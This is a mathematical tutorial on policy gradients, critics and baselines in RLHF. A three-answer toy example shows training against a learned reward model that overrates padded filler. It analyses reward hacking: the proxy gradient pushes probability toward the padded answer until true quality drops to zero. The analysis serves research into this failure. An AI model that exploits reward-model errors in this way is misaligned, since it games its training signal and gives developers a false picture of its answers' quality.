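# Policy gradients with a critic when the reward is a learned model that can be exploited

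## Background: policies, critics and learned rewards

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that train a system to pick its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable parameters. They move those parameters along an estimate of the gradient of expected reward, the direction that raises average reward fastest. Actor-critic methods are policy-gradient methods that also train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and so makes the estimate less noisy. Researchers developed both for problems like games and robot control, where the reward is a fixed part of the environment. AI developers now also use them to fine-tune language models on human preferences, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward comes from a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers rather than from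 an environment.

Under stated conditions, the policy gradient estimate is correct on average, and subtracting a baseline from the reward can make it less noisy without biasing it. These guarantees apply to whatever reward the training loop receives, even if that reward is wrong, as a learned reward always is to some degree.

### Policies, returns and values

A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is a probability distribution over actions $a$ given a state $s$, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training changes. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the tokens (word fragments) written so far, and the action as the next token. Actions earn numerical rewards, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the episode. Many treatments shrink later rewards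 by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, but RLHF implementations usually apply no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy makes every choice from there on. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the action in $s$ is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

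The advantage of an action $a$ measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero. So unless all the actions are equally good, some have negative advantages, even if every action is acceptable by an outside standard.

Reward models mostly score finished answers, not individual tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore describes the usual set-up as a one-step problem in which the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and one reward ends the episode. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this description fits better than one that treats each token as an action, since no token before the last receives a real reward. The two descriptions are closely related. An answer's probability is the product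 of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens, and if all the reward arrives at the end, every token has the same return. The token-by-token description also makes it possible to make predictions partway through an answer.

### One prompt, three answers

A toy case is enough to carry most of the argument. Take one prompt with only three possible answers: a plain one, a thorough one, and one padded with filler. The policy is a softmax with one logit (an adjustable number) per answer, so answer $i$ has probability

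$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use the same kind of policy, which they call tabular, for some of their proofs. This is a significant simplification because answers in an actual language model share parameters, so training on one answer changes the probabilities of others in ways that a tabular policy does not capture.

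Training starts with probabilities of 0.70 for the plain answer, 0.28 for the thorough one and 0.02 for the padded one. Their true rewards, the quantity the designers want to raise, are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.0 respectively. The value of the prompt is therefore $0.70 \times 0.5 + 0.28 \times 1.0 + 0.02 \times 0.0 = 0.63$, and the advantages are −0.13, +0.37 and −0.63. Judged by these numbers, training should move probability to the thorough answer.

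### Estimating the gradient

The expected reward is a sum over every possible answer. Three terms are easy; a language model has far too many to add up, so the gradient has to come from samples. The step that makes this possible is the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of the sum back into an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

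The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the score function. It points in the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest policy-gradient estimator, multiplies the score function of each sampled answer by that answer's reward and averages over many samples.

The policy gradient update uses the reward only as a multiplier, so there is no need to differentiate it, as Xiao and Zhu point out. The reward can therefore come from any source of numbers, such as a game score or a neural network. This is convenient, but it also means that the update uses a wrong reward in exactly the same way as a correct one.

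When a softmax policy draws answer $i$, the score function has $1 - p_i$ in component $i$ and $-p_j$ in every other component $j$. For the thorough answer, the score function is $(-0.70, +0.72, -0.02)$. Multiplying this vector by a positive reward gives an update that raises the thorough answer's logit and lowers the other two.

The estimate is random because the draw is random. An estimate is *unbiased* for some target if its average over all possible draws equals that target, and its *variance* measures how widely single estimates scatter around their average. For the thorough answer's logit, with the true rewards and one draw at a time, the estimate is −0.14 if the plain answer is drawn, 0.72 if the thorough one is and 0 if the padded one is. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average to 0.1036, which is the exact derivative, so the estimate is unbiased. But its standard deviation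 is about 0.385, nearly four times the derivative. Averaging roughly 1,400 independent draws would reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the derivative.

A baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from the reward before multiplying by the score function, giving $(r - b)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. A good baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate and, under certain conditions, leaves its mean unchanged. The value $V(s)$ is the natural choice because reward minus value estimates the advantage. This value isn't known exactly outside toy problems, so actor-critic methods train a critic to approximate it. The critic can serve as the baseline, and it can also replace part of the return, which is called bootstrapping.

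### A reward learned from comparisons

All of that took the true reward as known. In practice nobody can write down a 0.5 or a 1.0 for every answer a language model might give. What people can do is look at two answers and pick the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns such picks into scores. It assumes that each answer has a score $r$ and that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the gap:

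$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two options have equal scores, each is preferred 50% of the time. With a gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring option is preferred 62% of the time, and with a gap of 1.0, 73%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by imagining a judge who perceives each score with a random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever looks higher.

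The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a finished answer. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over a set of comparisons. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of every answer to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. This is one reason why the data do not in general determine a single best-fitting reward, as Zeng and colleagues note. Fixing the reward of some reference answer removes the ambiguity.

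Then the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Freezing is conventional but not necessary. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues that popularised learning from comparisons, the reward predictor kept training while the agent learned. Most pipelines also subtract a KL penalty, a cost on the policy's divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the policy at the start of training. The toy case starts without this penalty.

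The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because both can be language models that output a single number. The reward model scores a finished answer, and its score for a given answer stays fixed as the policy trains. The critic predicts, from the prompt or a partial answer, the average return the current policy will earn from there, so its targets change whenever the policy does. In RLHF those targets come from the reward model, so a perfect critic would predict the learned score accurately even if that score were a poor measure of answer quality.

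The score that training actually uses is the proxy reward, and the reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. In the toy case they look like this:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Thorough | 0.28 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Padded | 0.02 | 0.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Mean under the policy | | 0.63 | 0.67 | +0.04 |

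The reward model misjudges only the padded answer. This mistake is realistic (Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF), and it barely changes the mean reward at the start, when the proxy mean is 0.67 and the true mean is 0.63.

Developers would also get little warning from the usual quality check, which measures accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order. On pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, this reward model is about 91% accurate, because nearly all such pairs compare a plain answer with a thorough one. If the three possible pairs are weighted equally, its accuracy is one in three. Razin and colleagues warn more generally that accuracy measured on one set of outputs can mislead when the policy in training produces different ones.

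### Where PPO, RLOO and GRPO get their advantages

In practice, RLHF usually uses one of a few algorithms. For this report, the relevant part of each algorithm is the number it multiplies into the gradient.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic by squared error alongside the policy. At every token, PPO computes a one-step surprise, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. It then uses generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the surprises from that token onward, weighting the one $k$ steps ahead by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the observed return minus the critic's prediction, while smaller values of $\lambda$ rely more on bootstrapping.

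REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts from each answer's reward the mean reward of the others. Ahmadian and colleagues liken this mean to a parameter-free value function that is estimated again at each training step.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also draws a group of answers, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the answer's own, from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives the result as its advantage.

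GRPO does not use a critic, but it still needs a source of reward, which on mathematics problems may be an automatic check of the final answer. Zeng and colleagues remark in passing that GRPO does not need an estimated reward model, but their step-by-step protocol for it takes the reward model's parameters as an input.

PPO and GRPO also limit how far one batch of data can move the policy. They multiply each advantage by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and clip this ratio to a narrow band around 1. The KL penalty is separate and uses a different comparison policy, though Xiao and Zhu use the same symbol for both comparison policies. Clipping seems to matter little in this setting, since Ahmadian and colleagues found that it was active less than 5% of the time on average in their RLHF runs.

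Suppose a group of four draws contains two plain answers, one thorough and one padded. With the proxy rewards, RLOO gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.33 and the thorough answer zero. GRPO gives them +1.63 and zero. PPO with a perfect critic, treating each answer as a single action, subtracts 0.67 from each reward and gives them +1.33 and +0.33. With the true rewards, RLOO would have given the padded answer −0.67 and the thorough one +0.67. Only about 8% of groups of four contain a padded answer at the start of training, but in those groups all three methods give the largest advantage to the padded answer, which has the lowest true reward.

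Every step of that arithmetic is correct, and the noise is no worse than usual. How useful are the guarantees of policy-gradient theory once the two reward columns differ, and which column do they apply to?

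## Check what the gradient estimate is unbiased for

The guarantees apply to the proxy reward, because that is the reward used in training. They hold only under four assumptions: the reward function does not depend on the policy's parameters, the samples come from the current policy, differentiation and expectation can be interchanged, and the action values are exact or come from a critic that meets the compatibility conditions. A line-by-line derivation shows where each assumption is used, and no step requires the reward to be accurate.

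### One answer, one reward

Fix a prompt $x$ and let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward of the policy's answer to it. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_y \nabla_\theta \big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\big] && (1)\\
&= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta r(x,y) && (2)\\
&= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) && (3)\\
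&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) && (4)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] && (5)
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 moves the gradient inside the sum. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so this step is the ordinary rule for differentiating a sum. Infinite sums need further justification. For episodes with no fixed length, *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the episode ends with probability one. The expected length is then finite, and the paper uses this to justify swapping the order of sums and averages.

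Line 2 applies the product rule, and line 3 drops its second term. This is valid if changing $\theta$ does not change the reward of a given answer. Williams (1992) takes the same step in the original proof, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, because the weights do not affect the reward once the output is fixed. He also states what he calls a tacit assumption, that the distribution of rewards for a given input and output does not change over time. A frozen reward model meets both requirements, because its weights are separate from the policy's and do not change. The case is harder when developers retrain the reward model on the policy's own answers.

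Line 4 uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which requires every answer to have positive probability, as a softmax ensures. Line 5 writes the sum as an average over answers from $\pi_\theta$, so the answers must be generated with the same $\theta$ that appears in the score function. Subtracting a baseline from $r$ leaves the average unchanged because the score function has mean zero under the policy.

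### Many tokens

The policy gradient theorem extends this to sequences of actions. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove it both for average reward per step and for discounted reward from a fixed start. The second version is the relevant one here. It begins from two definitions, where $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that the next state is $s'$:

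$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Differentiating the first gives

$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \big[ Q(s,a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla Q(s,a) \big]$$

If neither $R$ nor $P$ depends on $\theta$, differentiating $Q$ leaves only the future-value term, so $\nabla Q(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \nabla V(s')$. The condition on $R$ is the fixed-reward assumption again, and the condition on $P$ is a similar assumption about the environment. This second condition holds trivially for a model that only writes text, since appending the chosen token determines the next state. For a model that calls tools or talks to users, $P$ describes how the tools and users respond to a given text, and we assume that updating the model does not change this.

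The gradient of $V(s)$ now contains the gradient of $V(s')$, which the same formula expands in turn. Unrolling it from the start state gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(S_t, A_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big]$$

The result contains no derivative of the state probabilities, even though changing the policy changes which states come up, because the action values of earlier steps already account for where those steps lead. Sutton and colleagues identify the absence of this derivative as the property that makes sampling convenient. The factor $\gamma^t$ in front is easy to overlook, and most implementations leave it out.

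$Q(s,a)$ is by definition the average return after taking $a$ in $s$, so an observed return can replace it without biasing the gradient estimate. With no discount and one reward at the end, the token-level terms add up to the whole-answer formula in line 5. Williams covered this case earlier as episodic REINFORCE, in which one reward arrives after $k$ steps and multiplies the sum of the $k$ score functions.

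### When an imperfect critic gives an exact gradient

Observed returns are noisy, so it is tempting to put a critic's estimate $f_w(s,a)$, with weights $w$, in place of $Q(s,a)$. Let $d(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s)$ be the discounted frequency of state $s$. The substitution changes the expected update by

$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \big[f_w(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

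In general this isn't zero. Sutton and colleagues found two conditions that make it zero even when the critic is wrong. The first, compatibility, ties the critic's form to the policy's:

$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The second is that training has brought the critic's squared error to a stationary point, with states weighted by $d$ and actions by the policy:

$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \big[Q(s,a) - f_w(s,a)\big]\, \nabla_w f_w(s,a) = 0$$

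The compatible-critic theorem is that under these two conditions

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a f_w(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The proof uses compatibility, which gives $\pi_\theta \nabla_w f_w = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$. The stationarity condition then becomes $\sum_s d(s) \sum_a [Q - f_w]\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = 0$. The left side is the negative of the change in the expected update, so the change is zero.

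The critic's errors can therefore be large, as long as they are orthogonal to the score function. Konda and Tsitsiklis independently reached much the same result in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* and described it geometrically. Each component of the gradient is an inner product between the action values and one component of the score function, so the critic only has to estimate the projection of the action values onto the span of the score function's components.

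A variant of the toy case shows that a compatible critic can misjudge an answer badly and still give the true gradient. Suppose the policy had a single length parameter, which adds 0, 1 and 2 times its value to the logits of the plain, thorough and padded answers. At the starting probabilities, the score function is −0.32 for the plain answer, 0.68 for the thorough one and 1.68 for the padded one, and the true gradient is 0.0784. A compatible critic is one weight times those three scores, and least squares on the true rewards gives a weight of about 0.304. The critic's advantages are then −0.10, +0.21 and +0.51, although the padded answer's true advantage is −0.63. Multiplying each of the critic's advantages by the answer's probability and score function, then summing, still gives 0.0784. This policy can favour the thorough answer over the padded one only through length, so the critic can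 miss the difference between them without harming the gradient.

The theorem is hard to use at scale. A compatible critic has one weight for every policy parameter, so for a language model the critic must be as large as the model. Sutton and colleagues report a remark by Tsitsiklis that a critic linear in the score function may be the only compatible kind. Such a critic averages to zero over the policy's actions in every state, so it estimates advantages rather than action values. The critic must also adapt as the policy changes. Sutton and colleagues' convergence proof fits the critic fully to the current policy before each policy update. Konda and Tsitsiklis update both at once, but the ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's must go to zero.

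PPO's critic is not compatible in this sense, because it predicts $V(s)$, which does not depend on the action. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discount, this does not bias the gradient estimate, since the critic serves only as a baseline. With $\lambda < 1$, the critic's predictions enter the target, and the theorem does not rule out bias from their errors. A compatible critic would not fix a bad reward model either, because a compatible critic fitted to proxy rewards would recover the proxy gradient exactly.

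### What breaks the conditions in practice

| Practice | Assumption it breaks | When the bias disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Several updates on one batch, or generation that lags behind training | Samples come from the current policy | One update per fresh batch |
| Clipping the probability ratio | The ratio fully corrects for old samples | No sample hits the clip, as on the first update of a batch |
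| Discarding answers that reach the length limit | Every sampled answer counts | No answer reaches the limit |
| Discounted values without the factor $\gamma^t$ | States carry their discounted frequencies | $\gamma = 1$, or one-step episodes |
| Bootstrapping from a learned critic | Action values are exact or compatible | An exact critic, or $\lambda = 1$ with $\gamma = 1$ |

**Stale samples.** After the first update on a batch, the policy that generated the batch is no longer the one in training. If each answer is a single action, multiplying each term by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$ corrects for this exactly, because the old policy's probabilities cancel, leaving line 5. The denominator must be the answer's probability under the policy that generated it. *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) considers training on answers from an outside source and shows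 that dividing by the policy's own earlier probabilities, instead of the source's, biases the estimate systematically. Even with the source's probabilities, the variance grows as source and policy diverge, and no weighting can recover answers that the source never produces.

PPO-style training of language models generally applies the ratio one token at a time. *BAPO* (2025) describes this per-token ratio as correcting for the mismatch between the two policies, but it corrects only for how likely each policy was to choose the token given the preceding text. The preceding text still follows the old policy's distribution, and the advantage still measures how well the old policy would have continued. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) identifies these delayed advantages, together with dropped or clipped ratios, as the sources of bias in PPO's updates. It bounds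 the bias, and its convergence argument depends on the bias not growing too fast while PPO reuses a batch.

PPO maximises the smaller of the ratio times the advantage and the clipped ratio times the advantage. This objective is flat, so a sample contributes no gradient, when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above the clipping band, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below the band.

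With PPO's advantages from a perfect critic, one fairly large gradient step on the previous section's group of four answers (two plain, one thorough, one padded) moves the policy from (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) to about (0.672, 0.304, 0.025). The ratios are now 0.96, 1.08 and 1.24, so only the padded answer is outside a band from 0.8 to 1.2. Averaged over all draws from the old policy, the next update without clipping would be (−0.127, 0.094, 0.033), which is the proxy gradient at the new policy. Clipping changes it to (−0.105, 0.104, 0.000), removing nearly all of the push towards the padded answer.

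This bias happens to help here, but only temporarily, because the next batch comes from the new policy and every ratio starts again at 1. The clip also depends only on how far a probability has moved, not on whether the reward behind the move was right. If the group had contained an unusual but excellent answer, the clip would have limited the update toward it just as much.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) writes PPO's gradient as the unclipped gradient minus a clipping-bias vector, which is (−0.022, −0.010, 0.032) in the example. The paper treats a long vector as a sign that the batch is badly out of date and shrinks the update accordingly. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) controls the distortion by stopping updates on a batch when the KL divergence from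 the old policy gets too large. A small divergence keeps most ratios close to one, but not necessarily all of them. The two policies in the example differ by a KL divergence of only about 0.002, and the rare answer's ratio is already outside the band.

How much any of this matters in ordinary RLHF is uncertain. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip was rarely active in their runs. Systems that generate and train at the same time have more stale data. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes one such system, which clips the ratio on only one side as a compromise between bias and variance. The paper reports that in early tests this worked as well as PPO's clipping or slightly better.

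**Truncated outputs.** Generation has to stop somewhere, and some answers reach the limit unfinished. If the pipeline scores the fragment and keeps it, the estimate is still unbiased, but for the expected score of the policy with the limit attached. That is the right target if users will face the same limit. (The reward model may score fragments badly, but that is reward error and not a fault in the gradient estimate.)

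Discarding unfinished answers can bias the gradient. It removes their terms from the sum, which has the same effect, up to scale, as giving each one a reward equal to the baseline, or zero if there is no baseline. If the limit cut off only the padded answer and the pipeline used no baseline, discarding that answer would turn the proxy gradient into the true gradient, but only because the padded answer's true reward happens to be zero. If the limit cut off the thorough answer instead, discarding it would effectively give the best of the three answers a reward of zero and lower its probability.

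The policy gradient theorem contains two discounts: one inside $Q$ that shrinks later rewards, and a factor $\gamma^t$ in front that shrinks the contribution of later states. Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO, and found that all eight use the first discount but omit the second. Only one of the eight papers behind the algorithms mentioned the omission.

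One might hope that the shortened update is the gradient of some other sensible objective. Nota and Thomas prove that it need not be the gradient of anything. In their counterexample, the agent must pick the right action twice in a row to earn a reward of 1, and it does so with probabilities $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$. The expected update is

$$F_1 = \gamma\, \sigma'(\theta_1)\, \sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\, \sigma'(\theta_2)$$

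For a smooth function, the order of differentiation does not matter, so if $F$ were a gradient, $\partial F_1/\partial \theta_2$ would equal $\partial F_2/\partial \theta_1$. The first is $\gamma\, \sigma'(\theta_1) \sigma'(\theta_2)$ and the second is the same without the $\gamma$, so they are equal only when $\gamma = 1$.

Their other example is more alarming. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action A over action B in every state. Choosing A throughout gives rewards of +1, then −2, then +100, while choosing B throughout gives −1, then +2, then −100. With $\gamma = 0$, only immediate rewards count. The first state contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$, so the total is always negative and the policy drifts towards B, which has the worst possible discounted return (−1) and total return (−99). Restoring the missing factor would remove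 the second state's contribution and send the policy to A. Zero is an extreme discount, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for discounts of 0.99 and above when episodes are long.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the mismatch. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that several popular discounted algorithms in that family were biased, contrary to their designers' claims, and argued that the bias made them better suited to maximising average reward. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. Nota and Thomas concede that algorithms without the factor work well in practice and that nobody has fully explained why. Their own result covers only updates under the current policy, and does not rule out that PPO's objective for one fixed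 batch has a valid gradient. RLHF mostly avoids the problem by using $\gamma = 1$, but it returns if developers discount rewards over many steps, for example to train a model on long tasks.

### Two gradients, three claims

Suppose now that every condition holds, so the samples are fresh, nothing is clipped or discarded, and there is no discount. For the three-answer softmax policy, component $i$ of the gradient is $p_i (r_i - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward under the policy (0.63 for the true rewards and 0.67 for the proxy).

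| | Plain | Thorough | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.091 | +0.104 | −0.013 |
| Proxy gradient | −0.119 | +0.092 | +0.027 |

The true gradient lowers the padded answer's logit, while the proxy gradient raises it. The padded answer's probability rises slightly at first even along the true gradient, because the plain answer's logit falls so fast, but it rises nearly four times as fast along the proxy gradient. More samples, a better baseline or a perfect critic would bring the estimate closer to the proxy gradient in the bottom row, but no closer to the true gradient in the top row.

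People who call a policy gradient "unbiased" may mean any of three things. The first is that the estimate averages to the proxy gradient, which the derivation proves. The second is that it averages to the true gradient. This also requires the product of the reward error and the score function to average to zero, and here it doesn't. The third is that following the estimate will improve the policy, which is less closely related to bias than one might expect.

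An update based on an unbiased gradient estimate can easily make the policy worse. With the true rewards, one draw per update and no baseline, the draw is the plain answer with probability 0.70. Its reward of 0.5 then makes the plain answer more likely, so a small step lowers the expected true reward, even though the estimates average to exactly the true gradient over all draws. Williams notes that with two possible outputs, rewards that are always positive and no baseline, training behaves like a biased random walk and has some chance of settling on the worse output.

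A biased estimate can also improve the true reward. In the table, the proxy gradient and the true gradient have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so a short step along the proxy gradient raises the expected true reward about 95% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. Someone monitoring true quality early in this run would see it go up.

Convergence theorems don't help tell the two cases apart. Under conditions on smoothness, step sizes and noise, they show that the gradient of the objective shrinks to zero, and the objective here is expected proxy reward. Expected proxy reward approaches its maximum of 2.0 as the policy puts all its probability on the padded answer. In that limit, the expected true reward is 0, down from 0.63 at the start.

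## Choose the baseline and the critic

Fixing the reward model also fixes the proxy gradient, but developers can still choose how to estimate it, and that choice affects how many samples they need. In the three-answer example, the best baseline cuts the variance of a single-draw estimate almost twelvefold, but it doesn't move the estimate's average closer to the true gradient. A critic can move the average if its predictions replace part of the observed return, and the direction of the shift depends on the critic's errors.

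### A baseline leaves the average alone

Let $b$ be a number that is the same whichever answer the policy draws. Its contribution to the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first equality uses the condition, because we can move $b$ outside the sum only if it is the same for every answer. $b$ may depend on the prompt, on the policy's current parameters, or on the rewards of other answers drawn independently. It may also be badly wrong, because the proof holds for any value of $b$.

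When each token is an action, the same argument applies to each token, given the text so far. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove that the baseline at step $t$ can be any function of the states up to $t$ and the actions before $t$. The proof does not cover a baseline that uses later tokens, because the current token influences them.

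### The baseline with the least variance

The gradient estimate is a vector, so "variance" here means the sum of the variances of its components (the trace of the covariance matrix). Write $s$ for the score function. Since $b$ does not affect the mean, the baseline with the least variance is the one that minimises the expected squared length of the estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2 \|s\|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r^2\|s\|^2\big] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\|s\|^2\big] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]$$

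Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

The optimal baseline is a weighted mean reward that gives more weight to answers that move the parameters further when sampled. The usual reference for this result is *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004).

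In the example, the squared length of the score function for answer $i$ is $1 - 2p_i + \sum_j p_j^2$, which is 0.169 for the plain answer, 1.009 for the thorough one and 1.529 for the padded one. The plain answer makes up 70% of draws, but each one barely moves the parameters, so the optimal baseline is close to the thorough answer's reward.

| Baseline | Value | Variance of one draw | Mean of the estimate |
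|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.411 | (−0.119, 0.092, 0.027) |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.67 | 0.065 | (−0.119, 0.092, 0.027) |
| Optimal | 0.93 | 0.035 | (−0.119, 0.092, 0.027) |

All three estimates average to the proxy gradient. Moving the baseline a distance $d$ from the optimum adds about $0.43d^2$ to the variance, so a baseline lowers the variance if it is between 0 and about 1.87 and raises it if it is outside that range.

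The standard baseline is the policy's mean reward, which a value function predicts, but it can give the gradient estimate a higher variance than using no baseline. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives an example with two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 1. If the policy picks the better action with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)^3$ with no baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with the exact value as the baseline. The value baseline is worse whenever $p$ is above 2/3, and at $p = 0.9$ its variance is 64 times as large. The optimal baseline at $p = 0.9$ is 0.1, which reduces the variance to zero. The baseline has to be close to the worse action's reward because, although the policy rarely draws that action, the score function is nine times as large in magnitude when it does.

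Developers mostly use the mean reward as the baseline instead of the optimal baseline, which requires the gradient norm for every sampled answer and so takes a lot of computation. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to ignore the score function and pick the baseline that best predicts the reward.

### Generalized advantage estimation, step by step

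Even with a good baseline, the return after a token varies with every token sampled later. Generalized advantage estimation reduces this variance by replacing some of the later rewards with the critic's predictions.

It starts from PPO's one-step surprise $\delta_t$, computed with the critic's estimate $\hat V$ in place of the exact value. This is already an estimate of the advantage, with the immediate reward plus the critic's next prediction standing in for the action value. Adding up $k$ discounted surprises cancels the predictions in between:

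$$\hat A^{(k)}_t = \Big[\gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k}) + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}\Big] - \hat V(s_t)$$

Increasing $k$ adds noise but reduces reliance on the critic. Generalized advantage estimation averages over every $k$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. This average simplifies to the sum PPO uses, in which the surprise $l$ steps ahead has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^l$.

To see what a wrong critic does, write its error as $e(s) = \hat V(s) - V(s)$ and substitute. For $\lambda < 1$, the expected estimate differs from the true advantage, for the reward in use, by

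$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] - e(s_t)$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it behaves like a baseline and averages out. The sum generally does not average out, because the action affects which states come next. The sum disappears if the critic is exact, and at $\lambda = 1$ no critic predictions remain in the target. By contrast, Schulman and colleagues note that $\gamma < 1$ biases the estimate of the undiscounted gradient even with a perfect critic. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$. They attribute this to $\lambda$ adding far less bias than $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

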